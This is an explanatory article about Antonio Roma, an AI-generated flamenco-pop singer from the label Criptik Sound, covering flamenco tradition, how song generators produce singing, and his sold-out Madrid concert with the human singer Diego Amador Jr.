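# Antonio Roma, the AI-created flamenco singer whose Madrid concert sold out

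## Flamenco and singers who do not exist: the background

Antonio Roma is a fictional flamenco-pop singer whose recorded voice and image come from AI. Criptik Sound, a label that three Colombians founded in 2026, launched him on 14 August that year. Sky TG24's *Concerto di Antonio Roma tutto esaurito, ma cantante è creato con l’AI* (2026) reported that his first concert, at the Sala Galileo Galilei in Madrid on 3 February 2027, had sold out by 25 November, with about 500 tickets sold at 25 euros each. Diego Amador Jr., a flamenco singer from Seville, is to sing Roma's songs at the concert with a live band.

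### Flamenco and flamenco-pop

Flamenco is a tradition of music and dance from Andalusia, in southern Spain. *Computational lexical analysis of Flamenco genres* (2024), a study of its lyrics, divides it into cante (singing), toque (playing, mainly the guitar) and baile (dance). *Corpus COFLA* (Kroher, Díaz-Báñez and colleagues, 2015) describes the voice as the central and most expressive element of the music, usually accompanied by guitar and hand-clapping. A man who sings cante is called a cantaor. He learns melodies and vocal devices by ear from other singers, and few written scores exist.

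The compás, a repeating cycle of strong and weak beats, keeps the performers together. Expoflamenco, a flamenco magazine, distinguishes cycles of two beats, cycles of three, and the most characteristic kind, a cycle of twelve that combines twos and threes. In one common pattern the accents fall on beats 3, 6, 8, 10 and 12, so two groups of three beats are followed by three groups of two. Listeners raised on pop, with its even count of four, can easily lose their place. Some of the oldest songs have no fixed beat, and the cantaor sings them alone.

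Over this cycle the singer stretches and decorates the words. A melisma is a run of several notes on one syllable. In flamenco, according to Kroher and colleagues, it comes in groups of three, five or as many as seven notes, often on the last syllable of a phrase. The number of notes and their speed depend on the singer's skill. *Melodic Contour and Mid-Level Global Features Applied to the Analysis of Flamenco* (Gómez, Mora and colleagues, 2015) lists other features of the style: the voice slides between pitches, changes suddenly in volume, sounds breathy, stays mostly within one octave and keeps returning to a single note and its neighbours. It also uses intervals smaller than a semitone, the smallest step on a piano. All of this makes cante hard to write down. The software that Gómez and colleagues used to transcribe unaccompanied singing matched manual transcriptions 82% of the time with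 an allowed error of a semitone, and 70% with half a semitone. It failed most on noisy recordings and on rough voices in heavily ornamented passages.

The same researchers explain how a singer can make a shared traditional song sound individual. Each cante has a melodic skeleton, a few main notes in a set order, and the singer fills in the rest. They print two versions of one song, "En el barrio de Triana", by the cantaores Antonio Mairena and Chano Lobato. The two look quite different on paper, and an untrained listener might not recognise them as the same song. Experienced listeners recognise it by the order of the main notes, then judge the singer by what comes between them. They also prize duende, an intensity of feeling that they tie to the performer's own life.

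Flamenco lyrics also differ from those of a pop song. *Orígenes y taxonomía del arte flamenco*, a text from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, describes a cante as generally a series of four-line stanzas, each expressing a brief feeling or memory. The stanzas need not share a subject, and the guitar connects them.

Gitanos, the Roma of Spain, were central to the making of flamenco. Kroher and colleagues mention Jewish and Arab influences but give the Andalusian Gitanos the largest share in its present form. A few dozen Gitano families cultivated it in the nineteenth century, and cafés with resident singers, such as the one Silverio Franconetti opened in Seville in 1881, turned cantaores into professionals. People still argue over how to divide the credit. FSG's *16 November, International Flamenco Day* (2023), a notice from a Spanish Roma foundation, calls flamenco an art of Roma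 origin. Museu Virtual Gitano's *el flamenc* goes further, saying that almost all the notable non-Roma singers learned through close ties with Roma, some by marriage. Many scholars prefer a joint account, in which Gitanos shaped Andalusian material they shared with their neighbours. The curators of RomArchive, a digital archive of Romani arts, complain that Romani artists rarely get enough recognition for their contribution.

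That history is relevant to Antonio Roma because his makers gave him a Gitano look. Open's *Il caso di Antonio Roma che farà un concerto, ma non esiste* (2026) describes his long curly hair, untrimmed beard, purplish suede jacket, open shirt and string of black pearls as part of a Gitano aesthetic.

His songs, however, mix flamenco with pop and romantic ballads. Flamenco players have borrowed from rock, blues, jazz and Latin American music since the 1970s, and Pata Negra and Ketama were among the best-known groups to do so. Xataka's *Antonio Roma tiene 350.000 seguidores y no existe* notes that Raimundo Amador, one of Pata Negra's founders, is the uncle of the man who will sing in Madrid. Not everyone liked where the mixing led. Expoflamenco's *Defining Flamenco* recalls the pleasure of hearing the guitarist Paco de Lucía slip a few modern chords into a very traditional style, but says more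 chords and instruments followed until the result was "silky Euro-pop".

Flamenco-pop puts flamenco's melismas, guitar techniques and clapping into a pop song. Melodigging, an anonymous and therefore weak source on music genres, gives the fullest list of differences: verses and a returning chorus, drum kit, bass and keyboards, and usually an even four-beat groove in place of the twelve-beat cycle. Kroher and colleagues limited their collection of more than 1,800 recordings to what experts call classical flamenco, leaving out recent variants because those change and vanish too quickly. By that standard, Antonio Roma's records fall outside the tradition whether the singer is a person or an AI. They also require less of a voice than cante does, because a pop single is the same at every play, while a cantaor's admirers listen for what he does differently each time.

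### Invented singers before AI

The public has bought records by singers who do not exist since at least 1958, when Ross Bagdasarian raised the pitch of his own recorded voice to create the cartoon group Alvin and the Chipmunks. Horipro, a Japanese talent agency, introduced a closer precursor to Antonio Roma in 1996: Kyoko Date, a computer-animated young woman whom it presented as one of its own performers. A human singer supplied her voice. Animation then took far too long to produce for her to perform and respond to an audience live, so fans saw her in finished video clips. She never became very popular, and her appearances gradually ended by 2007.

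Damon Albarn, the singer of the British band Blur, and the comics artist Jamie Hewlett started Gorillaz, a band of four cartoon characters, in 1998. Albarn sings the part of the fictional vocalist, 2-D, and a changing cast of guests joins him on the records. At the first concerts, in 2001, the musicians played behind a screen that showed Hewlett's animations. On later tours they played in full view, with the cartoons above them. Audiences had always known that Albarn was the singer, and the band did not suffer when he appeared on stage.

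In 2007, the Japanese company Crypton Future Media released a singing voice as a software product called Hatsune Miku, with a drawn character on the box, a girl with long turquoise pigtails. The program uses Yamaha's Vocaloid technology to join and retune a large set of short speech sounds recorded by the voice actress Saki Fujita. A user enters a melody and types a syllable under each note to get a sung line. Thousands of amateurs wrote songs for Miku this way. Her concerts began in 2009. A projector shows the animated character on a transparent screen while human musicians play around it, and the singing comes from the software, as on the recordings.

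All four acts, including the Chipmunks, needed a person's voice, even if only as raw material. They also needed songwriters, arrangers or musicians for the backing, and illustrators or animators to create the characters' bodies. None of them looked or sounded human enough to fool anyone for long.

### What song generators changed

A song generator is an AI model that turns a text description, lyrics or a recorded melody into finished audio, including singing. A Miku user has to set every note and build the accompaniment separately, whereas a song generator can produce the vocal and the arrangement together, including breaths and slides between notes. Image and video generators can add a photorealistic face, so one person or a small team can create a performer's voice, music and image without a human singer, a band or a recording studio.

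An AI-created singer is a fictional performer whose recorded voice and image are both AI-generated, regardless of who writes the songs. The pace at which such singers have appeared in Spain suggests how much easier they have become to create. In early 2025 the Spanish artist Pedro Sandoval released songs with two AI-generated voices, ZKY-18 and Dirty Marilyn, after about three years' work, according to Euronews (2025). Univision's *Así suenan los cantantes creados con Inteligencia Artificial* presents All Music Works, a Spanish label whose artists are all AI-created. Its staff study trends, sketch a character on paper, and then use AI to develop a matching biography, lifestyle and repertoire. Criptik Sound, in its first year, has 14 employees and 15 AI-created singers.

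One person can also create an artificial singer. In the El País column *No papá; no es King África* (2026), the writer says his father listened to a blues singer on YouTube every night for a month. The video didn't disclose that the singer was artificial, and most commenters treated the song as the work of a new star. Father and son searched for about twenty minutes before they learned that an engineer had made it all. The songs had millions of plays. This is a single anecdote, but the father was a devoted listener who didn't know the singer was artificial, and neither Kyoko Date nor Hatsune Miku could have had a listener like that.

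Most AI-generated music attracts few listeners. The streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2026, Xataka reports, but in April such tracks made up only 1 to 3% of plays. Infobae's *Antonio Roma o cómo vender el 85% del aforo de una sala* (2026) reported that Antonio Roma, one of the exceptions, had more than 180,000 monthly listeners on Spotify on 19 November. Spotify's figure counts the different accounts that played an artist in the past 28 days.

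### Who writes, who sings on the record, who sings on stage

*¿Quién canta realmente?* (Crónica, 2026) argues that AI has begun to separate the voice, song, image and life story that a singer used to combine. Its example is Nyla Stone, another of Criptik Sound's creations, who has come close to a million monthly listeners. AI supplies her voice and the instruments, while people have a hand in the lyrics. Calling such music "made by AI" is too vague to be much use because it doesn't distinguish between these jobs, and coverage of Antonio Roma has suffered from the same vagueness.

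The reports disagree most about who writes the songs. Telecinco's *Antonio Roma, el cantante creado con IA que triunfa en las plataformas* (2026) states that AI creates them and that no artist composed the music. Infobae, drawing on an interview in El País, reports that Nicolás Pineda Melo, one of the label's founders, says he and his partners write the lyrics and compose the melodies themselves. Open describes the division most clearly, with the label's staff working on words and tunes and using AI for the arrangements and vocals. Giornale di Brescia's *Antonio Roma, chi è il cantante che non esiste* divides the work in much the same way. However, the account of human authorship comes from the label, which has good reason to stress the human share. Still, the founders are in a position to know, and their account does not fit Telecinco's. It is fair to say that, according to the label, people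 write the songs.

Every sung part on the records is a generated vocal, meaning a model produced it and no singer recorded it. The label says so openly, and nobody disputes it.

According to Open, Amador will sing the songs himself in February with four musicians, and the plan includes no holograms or video. Even careful reports get this part wrong. Sky TG24 writes that Amador lends his body to the AI-generated voice of the records, which suggests he will mime. Xataka first says that he will provide the voice, but then describes the affair as Milli Vanilli in reverse, with a synthetic voice and a real body. Milli Vanilli were a pop duo who lip-synced to other people's singing and were disgraced in 1990, when their producer admitted it. At best, the comparison applies only to the records.

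Amador is a stand-in performer, a human who sings an AI-created singer's songs in front of an audience. Gorillaz and Hatsune Miku didn't need one, because Albarn sings on the Gorillaz records and at the concerts, and software produces Miku's voice for both. Antonio Roma's audience in Madrid will hear a different voice from the one on his records. Il Giornale's *Concerto sold out a Madrid, ma il cantante non esiste* likens Amador and his musicians to a cover band, which is roughly right.

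## Criptik Sound and how it makes the records

Manuel Valencia, Sergio Vargas and Nicolás Pineda Melo (Nick Melo in some reports) founded Criptik Sound after working in music marketing. Infobae reports that they had handled digital strategy for the Spanish pop singers Aitana and Lola Índigo and the Colombian band Morat. Open adds the singer Antonio José. At Criptik Sound they do the same work of building an online audience, but for characters they invented.

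### A label with 14 employees and 15 singers

In *AI Record Labels Are Proliferating. But What Are They?*, Zinstrel distinguishes between labels of AI-created singers that have one creator with many personas and those that have many creators. Criptik Sound falls between the two because a single team of employees works on all 15 of its singers. Telecinco mentions Nyla Stone and Frankie El Poeta among the singers besides Antonio Roma.

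Il Giornale describes the 14 employees as authors, musicians and producers, and Open reports that they work on lyrics and melodies. Some of them must also make the pictures and run the accounts. For Antonio Roma this is steady work, since Giornale di Brescia describes photographs and videos that show him in everyday situations, as if he were a real person. The number of people who write songs may therefore be well below 14.

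Xataka puts the label's income at between 30,000 and 50,000 dollars a quarter. That averages roughly 670 to 1,100 dollars a month per singer for 15 singers, or 710 to 1,190 per employee for 14 employees, and the label also has to cover software, distribution and advertising. Spain's minimum wage in 2025 was about 1,380 euros a month, averaged over the year. If Xataka's figure is the label's total income, it can't pay for 14 full-time jobs in Spain. The employees may work part-time, or in Colombia, where wages are lower. The founders may also be making up the difference from savings, investors or other clients.

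### Releases and audience

Antonio Roma was launched on 14 August 2026. His first album, which has eight songs, came out on 21 August, and his second on 11 September. By 19 November he had a repertoire of more than thirty songs, according to Infobae. That is about one song for every three days since the launch, although the label may have had many of them ready beforehand.

His audience figures vary between reports, mostly because journalists checked them on different days. The lowest come from El País's article of 17 November, which UA.News' *The fictional singer has amassed hundreds of thousands of fans* summarises in English. *¿Qué queda de humano en la música?* (Arrilucea, 2026) gives the figures for 21 November.

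| Date in 2026 | Monthly listeners on Spotify | Instagram followers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November | over 100,000 | over 350,000 | UA.News, Xataka |
| 19 November | over 180,000 | 381,000 | Infobae |
| 21 November | about 185,000 | 387,000 | Arrilucea |
| 24 November | over 203,000 | 402,000 | Il Giornale |

The jump between the first two rows is too large for two days of growth. El País probably rounded down or used an older count, and later reports that still give 100,000 listeners seem to have copied it. The other three rows are more useful. From 19 to 24 November, the Spotify figure rose by about 13% and the Instagram figure by about 5.5%, or 4,200 followers a day. He had averaged about 3,700 new followers a day over his first three months, so the press coverage in November did not speed up his Instagram growth very much.

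On 29 November, Giornale di Brescia reported that Roma had about 570,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok combined, which would leave around 170,000 for TikTok. Open reported that he had almost 35,000 YouTube subscribers.

Roma has about twice as many Instagram followers as monthly listeners on Spotify. People can follow him because they like his face or the short clips, without ever playing a whole song. The counts don't show how many of these people live in Spain, let alone near Madrid.

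### What two million plays earn

"Un loco", his most popular song, had 1.98 million plays on Spotify and more than 2.2 million views on YouTube when MOW published *Evviva il sold out di Antonio Roma, il cantante fatto con l'IA*. Spotify divides a share of its revenue among rights holders, so the payment per play varies with the listener's country and subscription. Duetti, a company that buys the rights to independent musicians' recordings, estimated in early 2025 that Spotify paid an average of 3 dollars per 1,000 plays in 2024. At that rate, "Un loco" would have earned about 5,900 dollars on Spotify since August, before the distributor's cut and not counting songwriting royalties.

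That is 12 to 20% of what the label says it takes in each quarter. Semana's *La cantante Nyla Stone se volvió tendencia, sin embargo, no existe* (2026) reported that a song by Nyla Stone, the label's most popular singer, had more than five million plays by 1 September. At the same rate, that song would have earned 15,000 dollars, though over an unknown number of months. Together, the two songs could account for some 21,000 dollars, which makes the label's figure believable. It also suggests that the average per singer is misleading, because a few singers probably bring in most of the money.

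The 500 tickets for the Madrid concert come to 12,500 euros before costs, more than twice what "Un loco" has made on Spotify. The label can still afford to wait for a hit, because according to Xataka it saves the cost of studio time, recording and mixing, and it loses some staff time and computing if a singer fails.

### From lyrics to finished track

The label says people write the lyrics and the melody before AI takes over, and Sky TG24 reports the same order. Xataka quotes the founders as saying that the machine then "musicaliza" (sets to music) what they have written. That is an odd word if the melody already exists, since setting words to music normally means composing the tune.

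Telecinco, as the previous section described, credits the songs to AI. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because "writing the melody" can mean very different amounts of work. In El Comercio's *No existe, fue creado con IA, su canción se volvió viral*, Manuel Garrido-Lecca, a producer and music teacher, explains that the system can develop even a two-note melody that someone hums. Someone who hums two notes and someone who sings a complete verse and chorus into a phone can both say they composed the melody, but in the first case the AI has done nearly all of the composing. If the user enters only lyrics and a description of the style, the AI has composed the whole tune.

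The best evidence would be a dated recording of someone singing or playing "Un loco" before the label generated the track. A listener could then compare the two and hear how much of the tune survived. The song generator's project history would also help, because it would contain the text the staff entered and any audio they uploaded. Song registrations with a collecting society, which gathers royalties for songwriters, are weaker evidence because the people who register a song declare its authorship themselves. Semana identifies a human lyricist, Desireé Perea Garrido, for Nyla Stone, but Antonio Roma's songs are credited only to the founders or the staff as a group.

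The style of the lyrics doesn't show whether AI wrote them either, because people also write clumsy lyrics. Crónica finds overwrought phrases and mismatched ideas in the songs of several AI-created singers, including Nyla Stone, but warns against concluding that AI wrote the words.

Criptik Sound's founders have not named the song generator they use in the interviews that the press has quoted, and the journalists who have covered them have not named it either. A market survey by Los Andes lists Suno and Udio as the largest generators, followed by Google's Lyria, Mureka and others. Suno released v6 in September 2026. It accepts written instructions, reference audio, images and video, and lets a user change one part of a song or isolate one element of it, according to MDZ's *La inteligencia artificial que quiere hacer música con artistas*. Suno's paid plan includes the right to sell the results,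 as Infobae's *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026) notes. A record label would need that right from any service it used.

### How a song generator produces singing

Companies such as Suno publish little about how their models work. But research groups have released open models that do the same job, and their papers from 2025 and 2026 explain the main methods.

The first problem is the amount of data. CD-quality audio has 44,100 numbers a second for each of two channels, so a three-minute song contains almost 16 million numbers. A model that generated them one at a time would be very slow and would fail to maintain the song's structure. Developers therefore train a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress the audio. Its first half, the encoder, turns each short slice of sound into a vector (a list of numbers), and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the sound from that vector.

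Some systems then turn the vectors into tokens, whole numbers that a language model can handle as if they were words. The usual technique is residual vector quantisation. Take a vector z and a codebook, a fixed table of 1,024 vectors. The encoder picks the entry q₁ that lies closest to z and subtracts it. It then looks in a second codebook for the entry q₂ closest to the remainder, z − q₁, and repeats this with further codebooks. After eight rounds,

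z ≈ q₁ + q₂ + … + q₈

and the eight row numbers can stand in for the vector. The early codebooks capture the broad shape of the sound and the later ones correct the details. Each row number takes 10 bits, so with 50 slices a second the song needs 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 bits a second. CD audio needs about 1.4 million.

Other systems keep the vectors as they are and call them latents. *DiffRhythm* (Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses about 21.5 latents a second, so a song of 4 minutes 45 seconds, the longest the model makes, is a sequence of only about 6,100 vectors.

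The second step is conditioning, or giving the model the information that the song has to fit. Lyrics go in as text or as phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. DiffRhythm also needs the starting time of each line, and places the line's phonemes at that point in the sequence. *YuE* (Yuan et al., 2025) divides a song into verses and choruses and puts the words of each part directly before its audio tokens, because otherwise the model tends to stray from the lyrics as the song gets longer.

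A text encoder turns a description of the style into vectors. One Suno user, for example, asked for modern flamenco-pop with flamenco guitars and a male voice with feeling and "quejío", the flamenco singer's cry of lament. The model can follow such a request only to the extent that its training songs came with similar descriptions.

A music model can take a reference melody as audio tokens placed before the new song, which it then continues or imitates. Alternatively, software can extract the tune first. MusicGen, an instrumental music model that Meta released in 2023, does this with a chromagram, a chart of how strongly each of the twelve notes of the Western octave sounds at each moment. The model then generates new music based on the chromagram.

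Next comes the generation itself, and here there are two main methods. YuE is a language model, with an architecture much like that of a chatbot. It predicts each token from all the earlier ones and from the conditioning c:

p(x₁, …, x_T | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, c)

At each step it draws one token from the probabilities and adds it to the sequence. Yuan and colleagues found that a single stream of tokens for the whole mix made it hard to keep the words clear when the instruments were loud, so their model predicts two tokens for each slice, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment. At 50 slices a second, five minutes of music takes 30,000 of these tokens. A smaller model then fills in the finer codebooks.

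DiffRhythm works on the whole song at once. During training, its developers mix the latents x of a real song with random noise n in different proportions,

x_t = (1 − t) · n + t · x

where t runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the song). They train the network to predict the difference x − n, the direction that leads from the noise towards the song. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few dozen small steps. This is much faster than predicting tokens in order. Ning and colleagues report ten seconds for a full song with vocals and accompaniment.

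Systems of this second kind usually strengthen the conditioning with a trick known as classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the lyrics and style text, c, and one without them, u. The program then uses

u + w · (c − u)

with a weight w greater than 1. A higher weight makes the result fit the description more closely, but it also reduces variety. The word "flamenco" then tends to produce whatever was most typical of the training songs with that label.

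Newer models combine the two methods. In *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026), Gong and colleagues use a language model to expand a short request into a plan for the song, including the lyrics and a detailed description. A second model then uses the plan to generate latents by removing noise. The program can make a full song in less than two seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and it can also run on a home computer.

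In the last step, a decoder turns the finished tokens or latents into a sound wave. It has learned from recordings to reproduce breaths, consonants and room hiss, so hearing a breath on a record doesn't show whether anyone sang. Because generation is fast and involves chance, a user can make dozens of versions from the same lyrics and keep the best one. Choosing that version may be much of the human work in such a record.

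### One voice on thirty songs

A song generator given the same style prompt twice will usually produce two different singers, because many voices fit a description like "warm male voice, flamenco". This is a problem for a label that wants thirty songs by one singer. There are three common ways to keep the voice consistent.

The simplest method is to give the model a clip of an earlier song. YuE can take a short excerpt as the beginning of its sequence and generate a new song in the same voice and style. The match depends on the clip and can weaken over a long song. A clip of a quiet verse, for example, contains little information about how the voice should sound at full strength.

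A label can also train the model further on a set of songs with the chosen voice. Retraining a whole model is expensive, so developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a large table of the model's weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Gong and colleagues report that ACE-Step 1.5 can learn a user's style this way from a few songs.

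The third method, voice conversion, is applied to an existing song. One program separates the vocal from the instruments, another extracts the words and the pitch at each moment, and a third uses these to produce a new vocal with the timbre, or characteristic sound, of the chosen voice. The tune and timing stay the same, so a producer can start from any generated vocal or from a person's singing. Criptik Sound has not explained how it keeps Antonio Roma's voice consistent, and any of the three methods could produce records like his.

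### Why cante is harder to generate than pop

A cantaor, or flamenco singer, may sing seven notes on the last syllable of a line, where most pop songs would have one or two, and the lyric sheet doesn't show them. A model given only the text and the starting time of each line has to infer from its training how long to hold the vowel and what to sing on it. If most of the training songs move straight on to the next word, the model is more likely to produce a plain held note.

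Tokens and latents can represent any pitch, including those between the notes of a piano, so the basic design allows a model to produce them. But most modern pop vocals have been through pitch-correction software, which pulls each note to the nearest semitone, and a model trained on them will tend to do the same. A reference melody may not help. If the system converts the melody to a chromagram, which has only twelve places for the notes of an octave, a pitch hummed halfway between two of them is lost at the input. Extracting the exact pitch curve avoids this, but Gómez and colleagues found that pitch-extraction software is least reliable on rough, heavily ornamented voices.

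Rhythm is also difficult. Producers commonly describe a song to a generator by its tempo and time signature, but these convey little about the twelve-beat compás. Unaccompanied songs have no fixed tempo to enter, so the model has to time every phrase using only what it has learned about singing, and it has been trained mostly on music with a steady pulse.

A song generator can easily make many versions of a song, but it is harder to make variations that an experienced listener would accept as the same cante, because a written lyric doesn't mark which notes form the melodic skeleton and which the singer is free to change.

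Research on other ornamented traditions suggests a way to improve the singing. Shikarpur and colleagues (2024) built GaMaDHaNi, a model that generates Hindustani classical singing, from northern India, which like flamenco relies on glides and small changes in pitch. Earlier models of this music treated the melody as a string of separate notes and lost the movement between them. GaMaDHaNi first generates a detailed pitch curve, then produces a voice that follows it. A similar model for cante could let a musician draw or sing the melisma and keep its exact shape. It would need good recordings of the solo voice, and it would not produce the words or the guitar on its own.

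The shortage of suitable training data is probably the largest obstacle. *Music for All* (Mehta et al., 2025) surveyed the datasets used for music generation and found that only 5.7% of the hours came from non-Western genres. The researchers then gave two models, MusicGen and Mustango, extra training on small collections of Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, a tradition that uses intervals smaller than a semitone. This helped in some cases, but the gains were uneven, and they concluded that small datasets can't easily make up for what the original training lacked. Most such surveys would count flamenco as Western, but its singing has more in common with makam than with the pop songs that fill the rest of the data.

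Even a thorough collection of flamenco is small compared with the data used to train these models. DiffRhythm's developers trained it on about a million songs, some 60,000 hours, of which 60% were in English, 30% were in Chinese and 10% were instrumental. They did not list Spanish as a category. If its recordings average four minutes, Kroher and colleagues' collection of classical flamenco lasts about 120 hours, or 0.2% of DiffRhythm's training set. Commercial companies have larger and more varied collections but haven't published how much flamenco is in them.

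Solak and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in commercial systems. For *Bias beyond Borders*, they generated 73,000 tracks with leading commercial song generators and compared them with real music by artists from 79 countries. The tracks were markedly worse in quality, and less like the real music, for regions with little recorded data. For some regional genres, they were closer to mainstream styles than to the genre requested. Generators should handle flamenco better than many of these genres, since Spain has a large record industry and Spanish is a major language of pop. But a drift towards the mainstream would be hard to notice in flamenco-pop, because a regular beat and a returning chorus are part of the style.

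This makes Antonio Roma's records a fairly easy test of what song generators can do. The label chose a style in which a model can add a few melismas and some guitar to a structure it handles well. The moments when the singer has to let go remain difficult. Crónica's reporter, writing about AI-created singers in general, finds that they stop sounding convincing when a song becomes more intense: the intonation is exaggerated, the voice jumps too sharply between registers, and the expression no longer seems to fit a human breath. That is one listener's judgement, and the models improve every few months, but it concerns the passages in which a flamenco audience would listen for duende.

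## The February concert: what was sold and who will sing

Antonio Roma's first concert will take place in Madrid at nine in the evening on Wednesday, 3 February 2027, with a human singer, the 33-year-old flamenco vocalist Diego Amador Jr. The tickets sold out in little more than a week.

### The sale, day by day

Most of the coverage draws on an El País report from 17 November. More than half of the nearly 500 tickets had sold by then, according to UA.News. Infobae, Il Giornale and Sky TG24 all cite El País by name, and Xataka and Open give much the same account, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When several of them write that other musicians refused the job, they are probably repeating El País, which got the claim from the label.

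Details also change when one outlet retells another's story. Mediafax's *Un cântăreț creat cu inteligența artificială face furori*, a Romanian summary of a Corriere della Sera article, changes the singer's launch date to August 2025 and describes his Gitano look as that of the city of Rome.

Telecinco added long quotations from the character's Instagram account, and Infobae added a new ticket count it had obtained. The earliest report of a sell-out is Il Fatto Quotidiano's *I fan pagano 25 euro i biglietti per vedere il loro idolo* (2026), which went online just before 6 p.m. on 23 November.

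| Date in November 2026 | Tickets sold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | more than half of nearly 500 | El País, in UA.News's summary |
| 18 | about 250 | Telecinco |
| 19 | 424 of 500 | Infobae |
| 23 | 500 | Il Fatto Quotidiano |

Open still reported about 250 tickets sold on 19 November, but that number was probably a day or two old, since Infobae gives 424 as the count when its article was written. Infobae reported in its headline that the hall reached 85% of capacity in five days, so sales must have begun around 14 November, three months after the label launched the character.

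If 250 tickets sold in the first three days, sales averaged a little over 80 a day. Another 174 sold in the next two days, or 87 a day. El País's report doesn't seem to have set off a rush, but it may have kept sales from slowing, as they usually do once the keenest fans have bought. These rates are rough, because El País may have counted a day before it published, and "more than half" could mean 255 or 290.

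At that pace the last 76 tickets would have sold within a day, so the concert may have sold out by 20 or 21 November. The reports only show that it sold out between the 19th and the afternoon of the 23rd. Most of the Italian coverage came after the concert sold out, so it can't have contributed to ticket sales.

The press has reported no change to the plan since then. On 29 November, Giornale di Brescia still described a single concert with Amador and four other musicians, and mentioned no second date or larger hall.

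### When the singer admitted he was not real

In Il Giornale's version, 500 people bought tickets, and the singer didn't reveal until after the concert sold out, in a video, that he isn't a real person. If that were right, the label would have sold a concert by a man whom many buyers believed to be real.

But Telecinco quoted the same admission on 18 November, when about half the tickets were still for sale. It also quoted the character's account naming Amador as the man who would bring him to life on stage. People who bought the remaining tickets could therefore have known both facts from the account or the news.

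Whether the admission came before the ticket sales is a little harder to settle. UA.News writes that the character admitted to being a concept and announced the concert in the same video. If that video was the first announcement, the admission came before every sale. The label could have opened the sale with an earlier post, but none of the reports describes one. Il Giornale places the admission after the sell-out, which is almost certainly wrong. Its reporter probably learned of both at the same time and put the admission last because it was the surprise.

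Some buyers may not have known that Roma was created with AI. According to Telecinco, the label made the video because many people had wondered whether the singer was real, so part of the audience had followed him for weeks without being sure. Someone who had seen only a friend's link to the tickets would have had to rely on the hall's listing.

### Live singing or miming

The reports also differ on Amador's job. Sky TG24 described him as lending his body to a generated voice, which suggests miming. MOW used the same phrase a day later, and its writer compared the concert to those of rappers who perform over their own recordings.

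The evidence that Amador will sing live is much better. Open writes that he will give the character his voice as well as his face. Il Giornale reports that he will perform live with a band, and Mediafax, following Corriere della Sera, reports that he will provide both the voice and the stage presence. The summary of Qué!'s *Antonio Roma, el cantaor IA, da su primer concierto en Madrid* (2026) also says that Amador supplies the voice. These outlets are not all independent of one another. Still, neither Sky TG24 nor MOW cites anything for the other version, and a label that only wanted someone to mime would have had little reason to look for a trained flamenco singer.

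The confusion may have come from a verb in the hall's listing, which says "interpretado por Diego Amador Jr." and could be referring to either the songs or the character. In Spanish, *interpretar* can mean to perform music or to play a part, as can the Italian *interpretare*. Amador will do both, but a journalist who took the verb only in the theatrical sense would conclude that he would play the character without singing.

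Nicolás Pineda Melo, one of the label's founders, told the press that he opposes shows without musicians. The four players will have guitars, a keyboard and a cajón, a wooden box that the percussionist sits on and plays by hand. Nobody has mentioned a bass guitar or a drum kit, which are usual in flamenco-pop. If these four are the whole band, they will have to rearrange the songs, and may sound closer to a flamenco group than the records do. The reports don't rule out recorded backing, which is common at pop concerts and could include a generated choir in the choruses.

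Amador will also have to decide how closely to follow the records. He can learn the tunes by ear, as cantaores normally do, though the voice on these records is AI-generated. UA.News reports that Amador does not intend to copy the character's manner. "I'll play this character, but I'll remain myself," he said. Roma has more than thirty songs, too many for most club concerts, so someone will have to choose which ones Amador sings.

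### Diego Amador Jr.

The label found Amador late, after several musicians had turned the job down because the project used AI, according to the organisers, who have not named those musicians. The founders came across him in an Instagram story. They liked his flamenco experience and noticed that he looked like Antonio Roma, with the same curly hair and beard and a similar way of dressing.

On Instagram, the label played up the resemblance and had the character call it something like the work of destiny. A more ordinary explanation is that an image generator prompted for a handsome young flamenco singer with a Gitano look will tend to produce the features most common in its training pictures, and many real flamenco singers have long curls and a beard. The label was also searching among those singers. Amador told El País that he found it funny, because the character looks like him and is "a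 bit" what he is.

His family background qualifies him for the part more than his hair does. The Amadors are one of the best-known Gitano families in flamenco, and Infobae counts him among the third generation of performers. His father, also called Diego Amador, plays several instruments and is best known for playing flamenco on the piano. His uncles Raimundo and Rafael formed the band Veneno with the singer Kiko Veneno in the late 1970s and later played together in Pata Negra.

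Raimundo spent part of 2026 touring with Pata Negra's songs and his own, 37 years after the group recorded its first live album in Barcelona, according to *Raimundo Amador*, Teatro Arriaga's notice for one of the concerts. It is therefore not unusual for a member of this family to sing flamenco mixed with pop, though it is new for a machine to have sung the songs first.

Amador told El País that he accepted because he dreams of his music reaching everyone and has to start somewhere. He hopes that people who come for Antonio Roma will go on to listen to Amador himself and to more flamenco. He also has no objection to AI, which he uses as a tool in his own music. Open reports that he doesn't expect it to replace human singers.

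He does need listeners. Infobae found that on 19 November he had fewer than 500 monthly listeners on Spotify, while the character had more than 180,000, at least 360 times as many. The hall in Madrid holds about as many people as he has monthly Spotify listeners worldwide. The gap is smaller on Instagram, where he has just under 15,000 followers and the character had about 25 times as many. A flamenco singer can make a living on stage without many people streaming his records, so the Spotify figure is a poor measure of his standing among flamenco audiences. But it does show that his surname has brought him few listeners on the platform where Antonio Roma found an audience.

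### The hall and its listing

Infobae quotes Alicia Almagro, the creative and marketing director of the Sala Galileo Galilei, defending the booking. She said that the hall sometimes struggles to find flamenco projects, that this one gives work to several musicians, and that using AI is not automatically bad.

Her point about work holds if the hall would otherwise have been empty that night, because five musicians gain a job. If it would have booked another band, the concert only moves the work from one group to another. Her remark about the shortage of flamenco projects makes an empty night a little more likely, though a hall can also fill a free date with rock or comedy. She didn't mention the likely commercial reason, that a full house on a Wednesday in February is good business for any club.

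The listing is titled "Antonio Roma en concierto" and names Amador as the performer. Xataka noticed that it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The hall describes the project as born "with the help of technology", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any record made in the past fifty years. The character's own video does use the term "artificial intelligence".

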